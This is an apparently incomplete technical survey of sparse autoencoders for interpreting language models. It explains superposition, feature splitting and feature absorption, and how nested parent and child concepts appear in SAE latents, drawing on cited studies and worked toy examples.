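# Parent and child features in sparse autoencoders: splitting, absorption and hierarchical designs

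## Sparse autoencoders and nested concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. For each input, a layer of the larger network produces a long list of numbers, its activation vector, and the SAE rewrites that vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. To interpret a dictionary entry, researchers look for what the inputs that activate it have in common. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, that responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

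The concepts that people look for in this way are often nested. Any token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models read text) that spells "short" also starts with S, and a picture of a tennis racket has something to do with tennis. The standard SAE is not designed to capture such relations. Its dictionary is a flat list, and its training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction and few active entries. Its treatment of nested concepts is therefore a side effect of training, and often an awkward one. A general entry may be replaced by several narrower ones as the dictionary grows (feature splitting), or stop activating on exactly those inputs where a narrower one is active (feature absorption).

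### Directions instead of neurons

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time works in some cases, such as the neurons in vision models that respond to curves and little else, but it mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

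One likely cause is superposition. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if each feature gets its own direction in activation space and the directions overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with tiny networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, in which one feature's presence looks like a faint presence of its neighbours. Interference stays low when features are rare, because they seldom occur together.

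A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$, so real networks have room for far more features than a two-dimensional example suggests. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy result generalises to real networks. If it does, features lie along directions that don't correspond to single neurons, and researchers need a method for finding them.

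### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be an activation vector. An SAE computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

The encoder (the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$) gives every dictionary entry a score. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets low scores to zero, which leaves $f(x)$, a long list of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number $f_i(x)$ by a direction $d_i$, which is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds everything up into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each dictionary entry is a *latent*, and it fires on $x$ when $f_i(x) > 0$. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise, over billions of activation vectors, a loss of the form

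$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The squared error measures what the reconstruction loses. The sparsity term $S$ charges for the use of latents, at a rate that $\lambda$ sets.

An SAE's *width* is its number of latents, and its *L0* is the average number of latents that fire on one input. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, all with an L0 below 300. Training aims for both sparsity and faithful reconstruction, but *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that at a fixed width, a sparser SAE typically reconstructs less faithfully.

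Good reconstruction and sparsity do not guarantee a good dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE that fires one latent per input. Such an SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every point in the space, but it would have no interesting structure.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Early ones, including that of Bricken and colleagues, use a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and an L1 penalty, which makes $S$ the sum of all the activations. L1 provides a usable gradient, but it penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, so it shrinks every activation towards zero. Training can also lower the penalty without changing the output, by halving an activation and doubling the length of its decoder direction. Bricken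 and colleagues prevent this by fixing every $d_i$ at length one, and Templeton and colleagues do so by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its $d_i$.

Gao and colleagues drop the sparsity penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest scores for each input and zeroes the rest, which fixes L0 at $k$. The drawback is that every input gets the same number of active latents, however much or little it contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces BatchTopK, which keeps the $kn$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ inputs, so the number of active latents can vary by input. In its experiments, some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide selection, so the latents active on one input no longer depend on the rest of the batch.

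The JumpReLU SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues gives each latent its own threshold, setting scores below it to zero and leaving scores above it unchanged. Training penalises the number of active latents (L0) instead of L1. Because this number changes in jumps, it provides no gradient for adjusting the thresholds, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient from inputs whose scores are close to a threshold.

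In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, whether a latent fires depends only on its own score, but in a TopK SAE, even a latent with a large positive score stays at zero if $k$ others score higher.

### Features and latents, encoders and decoders

The literature uses the word "feature" for two things. Templeton and colleagues apply it to the units of the SAE. Elhage and colleagues apply it to properties of the input that a network represents. They found this sense hard to define, and loosely defined it as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The terms below follow the glossary in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), which separates the two. A *feature*, or concept, is a property such as "starts with S", whether or not any part of an SAE tracks it. A *latent* is one unit of one SAE. The phrase "the SAE has a 'starts with S' feature"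 leaves unclear whether some latent fires on all the S-words, most of them, or an odd subset that happens to look complete.

Each latent has an encoder row and bias, which determine when it fires, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. The encoder and decoder need not match. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as a copy of the decoder, but the loss has no term that keeps them matched during training. Someone who names a latent from the inputs that activate it most has therefore seen only some of the inputs it fires on and has not examined its decoder direction.

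### Three relations that go by the name of hierarchy

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call feature $p$ the parent of feature $c$ if $c$ is present only when $p$ is present. Their standard example is "starts with S" as parent and "short" as child. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), which studies images, requires only that the child *typically* imply the parent. A racket in a photograph usually implies tennis, for example, but it may be a squash racket. The paper also lets a concept have several parents, so the hierarchy is a graph and not a tree.

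Implication is a relation between concepts in the data and doesn't depend on any SAE. To find a hierarchy in a trained SAE, researchers need a relation between latents, and they have used two. The first is *inclusion between firing sets*, where every input that activates latent $c$ also activates latent $p$. The usual version, which *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) calls activation coverage, measures the share of $c$'s firings on which $p$ also fires and counts the two as child and parent if that share exceeds a threshold. The second is *similarity between decoder directions*, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

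A small invented case shows how these come apart. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction $u$ of length one, and whatever else is particular to "short" as a direction $v$, also of length one and perpendicular to $u$. Other S-words give the activation $u$ (leaving out everything else about them), and "short" gives $u + v$. Here are two dictionaries, both of which reconstruct every activation perfectly:

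| Dictionary | General latent fires on | It writes | "Short" latent fires on | It writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | all S-words | $u$ | "short" | $v$ |
| Disjoint | all S-words except "short" | $u$ | "short" | $u + v$ |

The words are the same in both dictionaries, so "short" implies "starts with S" in both. In the overlapping dictionary, coverage is 100% and the cosine between the two decoder directions is 0. In the disjoint dictionary, which is the simplest form of feature absorption, coverage is 0% and the cosine is about 0.71. An analyst comparing firing sets would find a parent and child only in the overlapping dictionary, while one comparing decoder directions would find them only in the disjoint dictionary.

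Trained SAEs show similar mismatches. Cao and colleagues describe a latent that fires mainly on time words such as "today" and "morning" and that, by activation coverage, has three children. Two are specialised cases of the time latent. The third fires on words like "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time latent happens to be weakly active. Cao and colleagues also found a latent with no discernible meaning that fires on 20% of test tokens and has perfect coverage over most of the rarer, interpretable latents. Both examples come from the paper's own SAE design, which silences a child latent whenever its assigned parent is silent, so the design may account for some of that perfect coverage. However, they also report spurious pairs in other SAEs.

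Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, tested whether nested concepts have nested latents in 36 SAEs of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The concepts nest by construction (every token that starts with "st" starts with "s"). For each concept they picked the latent that fired on the fewest tokens while still covering 70% of the concept's tokens. Of 58,104 nested pairs of concepts, only 0.8% gave latents whose firing sets were properly nested. In 39% of pairs both concepts led to the same latent, and in 29% neither firing set contained the other. The 0.8% figure is low partly because the test requires complete inclusion, which a single stray token breaks. But nesting also failed outside spelling. Weekdays had their own latents, which fired outside the firing set of the latent for "time".

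Inclusion can also appear in data with no nesting. Zhang and colleagues used artificial clusters that partly overlapped, with none inside another. The latents shared by all of an inner cluster also covered 92–95% of its outward neighbour, while those shared by all of the outer cluster covered 70–73% of the inner one. The researchers attribute this to the shape of the encoder's regions.

Cao and colleagues propose keeping coverage but adding a condition that compares both decoder directions with the true direction of the child concept instead of with each other. In the invented case, the true direction of "short" is $u + v$. The decoder directions of both latents in the overlapping dictionary have a cosine of 0.71 with it, although their cosine with each other is 0. However, this condition requires a true direction obtained from outside the SAE.

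### Linear probes as a yardstick

Like most researchers in this area, Cao and colleagues get that direction from a linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. A linear probe is a simple classifier, typically a logistic regression, trained on labeled activations from a network. For "starts with S", researchers collect activations for many tokens, label each token yes or no, and fit a weight vector $w$ and a bias $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive on the S-words and negative elsewhere. They can then compare the inputs the probe classifies as positive with those on which a latent fires, and compare $w$ with the latent's decoder direction.

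The comparison is fair because a latent's encoder computes the same kind of function as the probe, a weighted sum with a cut-off. If a probe can pick out the S-words at some layer, a single ReLU latent could too, so a latent that misses some of them points to a problem in the SAE rather than a gap in the model's activations. The probe does have the advantage of being trained on labels, which SAE training doesn't use.

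First letters make a good test case because the labels are unambiguous and need no annotation. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that list a few words with their first letters and then present a new word. They recorded the activations at the new word and held back 20% of the data for testing.

A probe reflects the assumptions of whoever wrote its labels. Gao and colleagues, who used 61 labelled tasks to check whether SAEs recover known features, concede that this relies heavily on a view of which features are natural. Among the Gemma latents that Zhang and colleagues examined, the one that best fitted words starting with "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Such latents seemed to track something like "this letter near the start". Judged against a first-letter probe, a latent like this makes errors, though it may track its own concept perfectly well. A probe also shows only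 that information can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses a latent, Chanin and colleagues set individual latents to zero and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell.

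## Feature splitting as dictionaries grow

Bricken and colleagues noticed feature splitting when they trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Latents with related meanings tended to form clusters, and the clusters gained latents as the dictionary grew. The number of latents dedicated to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as strings of letters and digits, went from one to three to many more.

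The 512-latent SAE has a single base64 latent, which seems to fire on every base64 token. In the 4,096-latent SAE, three latents together cover the same tokens. One fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. They predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which merges adjacent digits into one token, so another digit never follows a single-digit token. The third latent follows no obvious rule, but the strings that activate it most decode to readable text, unlike the top strings for the letter and digit latents.

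Similarly, one latent in the 512-latent SAE fires on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of generic continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". The 16,384-latent SAE has one such latent for machine learning, which favours "dataset" and "classifier", and another for abstract algebra and topology, which favours "quotient" and "subgroup". Bricken and colleagues linked latents across widths when their activations were similar enough. Some latents split at the next width and others merged, so a narrow latent could descend from two broad ones and the resulting graph was not a tree.

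The pattern also appeared in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) cites an example from the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on it. The widest SAE has neighboring latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio, while a smaller SAE has a broader San Francisco latent. The larger SAEs also had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent at all, so not all of the added width went into splitting. In a sample of ten million tokens, about 2% of the latents in the 1-million SAE never fired, against 35% in the 4-million SAE and 65% in the 34-million one. A 32-fold increase in width therefore gave only about 11 times as many latents that fired in the sample.

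### Detecting a split inside one SAE

Comparing widths requires several SAEs trained on the same activations. Chanin and colleagues use a test that needs only one SAE and a labelled concept, such as "starts with L". The test uses k-sparse probing, in which a linear probe is trained on only $k$ of the SAE's latents. To choose the latents, they fit a probe to all of them with an L1 penalty on its weights and keep the $k$ with the largest weights. They then train an ordinary probe on those $k$ latents and record its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that really start with L) and recall (the share of L-tokens that the probe flags). They repeat this for $k$ from 1 to 15 and count a split whenever one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03.

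One example of feature splitting comes from Gemma Scope, a collection of open SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. In the layer 0 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, two latents align with the "starts with L" probe. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that begin with a capital "L". A probe that uses both latents does clearly better than a probe that uses only one. For the letter N, adding a second latent improves the probe very little.

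Chanin and colleagues chose the 0.03 threshold by inspecting cases like "L", where F1 jumped by 0.05 to 0.1. Suppose one latent fires on exactly the lower-case L-words, which make up 90% of all L-words. Its precision is 1 and its recall 0.9, so its F1 is about 0.95. Adding a perfect upper-case latent raises F1 to 1, and the gain of 0.05 counts as a split. If upper-case words made up only 4% of the total, the gain would be 0.02 and would not count. Even with perfect latents, the smaller one has to cover about 6% of the concept's tokens for the split to be detected.

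Across the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the number of splits per letter rose as L0 fell. Chanin and colleagues don't consider such splits a problem in themselves, because both L latents are easy to find and some analysts may prefer the pair to a single "starts with L" latent. They are instead concerned about absorption, which leaves gaps in a latent that looks general. The link with L0 is a clue to where the narrow latents come from, which is disputed.

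### Finer features or combinations

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries return a blurred version of it. They assumed that the model has many narrow features, and that features with similar effects on the output have similar directions. For example, several features might fire on full stops in different contexts, but all of them would predict a space followed by a capital letter, so they would produce similar neuron activations. A dictionary with too few latents for all these features covers each cluster with one broad latent, and as the dictionary grows, narrower latents replace the broad one. If this is right, the exact width matters less than it seems, because a small SAE gives a usable summary of a large one.

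The conjecture explains why small dictionaries contain many latents that fire on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These latents are odd because the model doesn't need to use neurons for them. It could get the same effect by learning which tokens tend to follow "P". In wider dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many "P" latents, each for a different context and with different effects on the prediction. They interpret the single-token latent as these latents collapsed into one.

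Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argues that the narrow latents are artefacts. He assumes that the model has fewer, more basic features, such as "the token is 'the'", "this is mathematical prose" and "this is physics writing", with nearly perpendicular directions. Some of these features often occur together, and the sparsity penalty is lower when one latent represents a frequent combination than when two latents represent its parts. On this account, a small SAE learns a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, and a larger one has room for "the" in topology and "the" in abstract algebra, although the model has no such features.

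For this to save anything, the latents for the parts must stay silent when the combination latent fires. A ReLU encoder can arrange that, as a commenter on Till's post pointed out. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of two features with perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length one, each either 0 or 1. Three latents are enough:

| Latent | Encoder score | Only feature 1 present | Only feature 2 present | Both present | Writes |
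|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | $x_1 - x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | $d_1$ |
| Feature 2 alone | $x_2 - x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | $d_2$ |
| Combination | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | $d_1 + d_2$ |

The reconstruction is perfect and only one latent fires at a time. When both features are present, L0 falls from 2 to 1, and the L1 penalty, which accounts for the length of the decoder direction, falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

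In a small dictionary, a latent for the combination can take the place of one for another feature. Suppose the SAE has only three latents and there is a third feature, perpendicular to the other two. Giving the last latent to the combination saves about $0.59\lambda$ in the loss each time features 1 and 2 occur together. Giving it to the third feature removes a squared error of 1 each time that feature occurs, at a penalty of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, and ignoring the shrinkage that L1 causes, using the latent for the combination gives the lower loss if the combination occurs more than about 15 times as often as the third feature. Till concludes that rare features may be missing from the dictionary altogether, and not just hidden inside combinations. The incentive to represent the combination disappears if the pair is uncommon. Chanin and colleagues gave a four-latent SAE four features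 that occurred independently, and it recovered each one separately. The most common pair there appeared in only about 1% of inputs, while every feature appeared in at least 5%.

Much of the evidence fits both the view that split latents represent distinct features and the view that they represent combinations of features. Bricken and colleagues stressed that split latents make different predictions, but latents for combinations could do so too. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is roughly linear in its decoder direction, so a latent that writes the sum of "the" and "machine learning" would also favour "dataset". Similar decoder directions are also ambiguous, since they could reflect features that the model packs closely together or combinations that share a component. The merging in the graph of Bricken and colleagues is stronger evidence for combinations. A latent for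 a combination has several parents by construction, whereas a broad latent that only splits into narrower ones should produce a tree. But broad latents whose boundaries shift slightly between dictionary widths would also produce some merging.

Till proposed adding a term to the SAE loss that penalises similar decoder directions. If the true features are close to perpendicular, the penalty should reduce reconstruction quality only slightly and free up latents for features that the SAE would otherwise miss. A commenter tried it with 8,192 latents on a one-layer model, and the reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828 at nearly the same L0. The drop is small, but it comes from one quick run, and the commenter did not check which latents had changed. Till also suggested checking whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is roughly the sum of the directions for its parts. Later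 work on decoder directions tested a similar idea.

### Which latents of a wider SAE are new

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, systematically compares SAEs of different widths. They trained eight SAEs, with widths from 768 to 98,304, on GPT-2 small, an early open model from OpenAI. All eight use the residual stream at layer 8, which is the running vector to which each layer adds its output. The researchers also used two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

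SAE stitching copies a latent from the wider SAE into the narrower one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is a *novel latent*, which carries information the narrow SAE lacked. If the error rises, it is a *reconstruction latent*, which duplicates information the narrow SAE already represented. Testing every combination would take too long, so the method sorts latents by decoder direction. A latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every decoder direction in the narrow SAE is below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma.

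Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-latent SAE. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. Where this latent fires, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all 657 latents to the 768-latent SAE lowers its error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% gap between the two SAEs. Between two SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7, so chance differences between training runs can explain only a small part of the 657.

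Reconstruction latents can't simply be added, so Leask and colleagues swap them in. They connect latents from the two SAEs whose cosine similarity exceeds the cutoff, then swap each connected group as a whole. The swaps lower L0 on average. Their effect on the error is less clear, because it falls on average according to the paper's main text but generally rises according to an appendix caption. The researchers move step by step from 768 to 12,288 latents by alternating additions and swaps.

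Some groups of latents showed ordinary splitting, with two narrower latents replacing one. In others, a single latent of the wide SAE resembled several latents of the narrow one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this second case with coloured shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, for three colours and three shapes, so that two latents fire for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one per coloured shape, so that only one fires. These nine latents only combine the original six, although a "blue square" latent looks like a finer feature to someone who reads its top activations.

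The cosine cutoff doesn't cleanly separate novel latents from reconstruction latents. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent. An equal mixture of three has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though the narrow SAE already has all its parts. When Leask and colleagues added latents one at a time, those below the cutoff tended to lower the error, so most of them probably are new. But the exact split depends on the cutoff, which the researchers chose by inspection and had to change for Gemma.

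### Taking decoder directions apart

If the latents of a wide SAE are combinations, it should be possible to recover their parts. Leask and colleagues tried this with a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on activations. They used the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents (meta-latents), of which about four are active for each direction, so it must reconstruct every direction from a small shared set.

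The latent for Albert Einstein decomposes into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. To test whether such decompositions are informative in general, Leask and colleagues asked a language model (GPT-4o-mini) to pick a latent's description from five options, given descriptions of its meta-latents. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse.

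The meta-SAE results are good evidence that the latents of a wide SAE share components, and that the latents of a narrow SAE approximate many of those components. They are weaker evidence that the components are the model's basic features. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Because it is a sparse autoencoder, it will also express any direction as a few shared components, whether or not the model does so. Some of the components look more like associations than parts. For example, the decomposition of "Android operating system" includes Californian cities, and that of "rugby" includes references to Ireland.

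Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, uses the meta-SAE diagnostic as a training signal. The method alternates between training a main SAE and a small meta-SAE, and adds a penalty to the main SAE's loss for decoder directions that the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct. The penalty for latent $i$ is $\exp(-\lVert d_i - \hat d_i\rVert^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\hat d_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of $d_i$ and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly the penalty fades as the reconstruction gets worse. On GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents in the main SAE, the best setting lowered the average correlation between pairs of latents' firings by 7.5%. Automatic interpretability scores rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, but reconstruction error also rose by 9.3%.

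Levinson's examples show more splitting with such a penalty, although one might expect less because the penalty discourages combinations. The ordinary SAE has one latent for the word "too", while the jointly trained one has separate latents for "too" as in "too hot" and "too" as in "me too". "Let" splits into three latents, for suggestions, changes of topic and permission. In Gemma 2 9B, a latent for "cookies" splits into latents for baking and web tracking. In these cases a single latent covered unrelated meanings, as Bricken and colleagues would expect of a dictionary that lumps features together. Till's argument concerns a different kind of latent, whose narrow meaning is the sum of two broader ones. Both kinds can occur in the same SAE, so the dispute may have a different answer for each cluster of latents.

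Levinson's evidence is modest, though. The jointly trained SAE scored higher on only 51.6% of the matched pairs of latents. The original "too" latent had an interpretability score of 0.73, while the two latents it split into scored 0.68 and 0.17, so splitting didn't make the latents easier to describe. Levinson examined one layer in each of two models, and he calls the Gemma results directional because those SAEs had not fully converged.

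### What "no canonical units" establishes

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members can't be broken down further). The stitching results are evidence that small SAEs are incomplete, and the meta-SAE results are evidence that the latents of large SAEs aren't atomic. If both hold, widening the dictionary makes it more complete but less atomic, and no width gives the canonical set that many researchers had hoped a wide enough SAE would find.

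The conclusion covers SAEs of the kind that Leask and colleagues trained, and they say they don't know whether canonical units exist. A model could have a definite set of basic features that this training method fails to isolate. They studied only two fairly small models and no SAEs with millions of latents. They also varied width but hardly varied sparsity. The largest GPT-2 SAE was 128 times as wide as the smallest, but L0 stayed between 35 and 44 because all of the SAEs used the same sparsity coefficient. The composite latents could therefore come from the low L0 rather than the width.

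Leask and colleagues recommend that practitioners try several SAE widths and keep the one that suits the task. Their tests support this. When a probe could use only one latent to classify texts, for example by the sentiment of a review, the best width depended on the dataset. In a test that removes one concept and checks whether others remain, scores generally fell as the SAE grew, though not at every step.

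### When the general latent disappears

Choosing one width is harder if the task needs both general and specific latents. In *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Noa Nabeshima uses the term *fragmentation* for this problem, in which a latent for a useful general concept disappears and many specific latents replace it. The example is from a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents has one that fires on female names and on words such as "she", "her" and "girl". With 1,000 latents, a very similar latent remains, but it often skips the names Lily and Sue, which now have their own latents. With 25,000 latents, the closest match to the original fires only on variants of "she".

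The decoder direction of the wide SAE's "Lily" latent still includes the general "female" direction, but someone who looks at which latents fire will see only "Lily". If every name has its own latent, the activations no longer show that the model treats some names as commonly female. When "L" splits into upper-case and lower-case latents, by contrast, the two latents still cover the concept, and an analyst can easily recombine them.

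Fragmentation also makes it harder to trace a model's computation. If a later step depends on whether a token is a name, an analyst using a wide SAE may have to follow a hundred name latents instead of one. Narrower SAEs avoid this but lack the specific latents that other steps depend on. Nabeshima points out that the analyst would have to choose a width separately for every location in the model, and that no single width works where a computation uses both a general and a specific feature.

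### Atomic features and the return of lost parents

The theory of Peng and colleagues implies that fragmentation should be temporary. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ directions, called atoms, from a fixed set of $M$, and that the atoms are spread out enough for the vector to determine which ones it contains. They prove that, if the data include a rich enough range of combinations, the atoms are the only efficient dictionary. Any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least $2K$ entries for some inputs.

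A second theorem concerns SAEs that are too small to hold every atom. If such an SAE has $m$ latents, may use up to $K$ of them per input, and comes close to the best possible reconstruction, it recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds, by a constant factor, the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. A wider SAE should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues concede that the guarantee is weak because it may cover only a small fraction of the latents, but their simulated SAEs recovered many more atoms than it guarantees.

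Peng and colleagues' apparent disagreement with Till comes from different assumptions about sparsity. Till penalizes every activation, so merging two features that often occur together always reduces the penalty. Peng and colleagues allow up to $K$ active latents without a penalty, so a combination latent has no sparsity benefit when $K$ is high enough for each active atom to use its own latent. They argue that combinations appear when the dictionary is too small or L0 is too low.

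A version of the theorem covers nested concepts, where a child atom appears only together with its parent. A wide enough SAE should then have one latent that fires whenever the parent is present and others that fire for each child. The theorem does not determine the decoder directions. Because the child never appears alone, subtracting some of the parent's direction from the child's decoder direction and raising the parent's activation to compensate changes neither the reconstruction nor which latents fire.

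Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for search and comparison. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, and raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew. About 70% of the decoder directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most.

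For nested concepts, the clearest example is words that begin with "a". The table shows what share of the words with four longer prefixes activated the latent that best matched "starts with a":

| SAE width | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most words with those prefixes in place of a general "a" latent, and each carried part of the general "a" direction. At 131,072, the general latent appeared again alongside the specific ones. The median cosine similarity between decoder directions for letter prefixes also fell, from 0.144 in the 32,768-latent SAE to 0.008 in the largest. This suggests that clusters of similar directions come from shared components rather than from features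 that the model stores close together, as Bricken and colleagues had conjectured.

The parent may have returned because the largest SAE had more active latents, not because it was wider. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip at medium widths disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too low an L0, which fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that splits become more frequent as L0 falls. A low L0 might also explain why Nabeshima's 25,000-latent SAE had lost its latent for female words, since that SAE averaged only 30 active latents per token. But Nabeshima's model and data were very different, and the TinyStories experiment didn't include an SAE with a much higher L0.

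The evidence for atoms also has gaps. Peng and colleagues treat latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms when they describe smaller SAEs as mixtures, but those latents could be mixtures too. They also count two directions as a match at a cosine similarity of 0.7, so an atom would just match an equal mixture of itself and one other atom. It is harder for such a mixture to pass their other measure, which compares when latents fire and how strongly. By that measure, a smaller share of latents last, 60% for one model and 66% for the other. The embedding models also differ from the settings where others found splitting, because each vector summarises a whole text instead of a single token in context. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream of a language model next.

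## Feature absorption and why sparsity rewards it

Nabeshima's 1,000-latent SAE had a latent for female words that often did not fire on the names Lily and Sue. Chanin and colleagues found similar gaps in latents for first letters and named this *feature absorption*. In absorption, an input has the parent feature, but a more specific latent fires and the parent latent does not. The specific latent's decoder direction includes part of the parent's direction, so it adds the parent feature to the reconstruction in place of the parent latent.

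The condition on the decoder distinguishes absorption from an ordinary miss. A latent whose threshold is too high also fails to fire on some inputs that contain its feature, but then the reconstruction lacks the feature's direction and the error rises. Under absorption the reconstruction can be complete, so reconstruction error and L0 alone are not enough to detect it.

Absorption also differs from harmless splitting, where an analyst can state the boundary between the latents, such as those for lower-case and upper-case L. Nothing about the spelling of "short" sets it apart from other S-words. The "starts with S" latent misses it only because the dictionary happens to have a latent for "short", which an analyst will label with the word and not with its first letter. To collect all the S-words, the analyst would have to know which of thousands of word latents also carry the "starts with S"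 direction.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the reverse outcome, in which the dictionary has a latent for the shared direction of a family such as fruit but no separate latents for apple, banana and pear. They distinguish this from two other senses, one concerning whether a child latent fires on a particular input and the other whether a latent skips part of its concept. They place the work of Chanin and colleagues under the latter sense, which is the one used here. Absorption also differs from hedging. Hedging is a fault of SAEs that are too narrow, but *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes absorption as getting worse as SAEs get wider.

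### Four features in fifty dimensions

To find out what causes the gaps, Chanin and colleagues built a toy model in which they knew the true features. The features were four perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each, always at strength 1. Each input was the sum of the features present. They trained an SAE with four latents, one for each feature, on 100 million of these inputs with an L1 penalty.

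When the four features occurred independently, each latent's encoder and decoder lined up with a single feature. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only in inputs that also contained feature 0, while keeping it in 5% of all inputs. This made feature 0 the parent and feature 1 the child. The latents for features 2 and 3 came out as before, but the other two formed the same kind of disjoint dictionary as in the invented "short" example. The parent latent fired only when feature 0 was present without feature 1, and the child latent's decoder contained the directions of both features.

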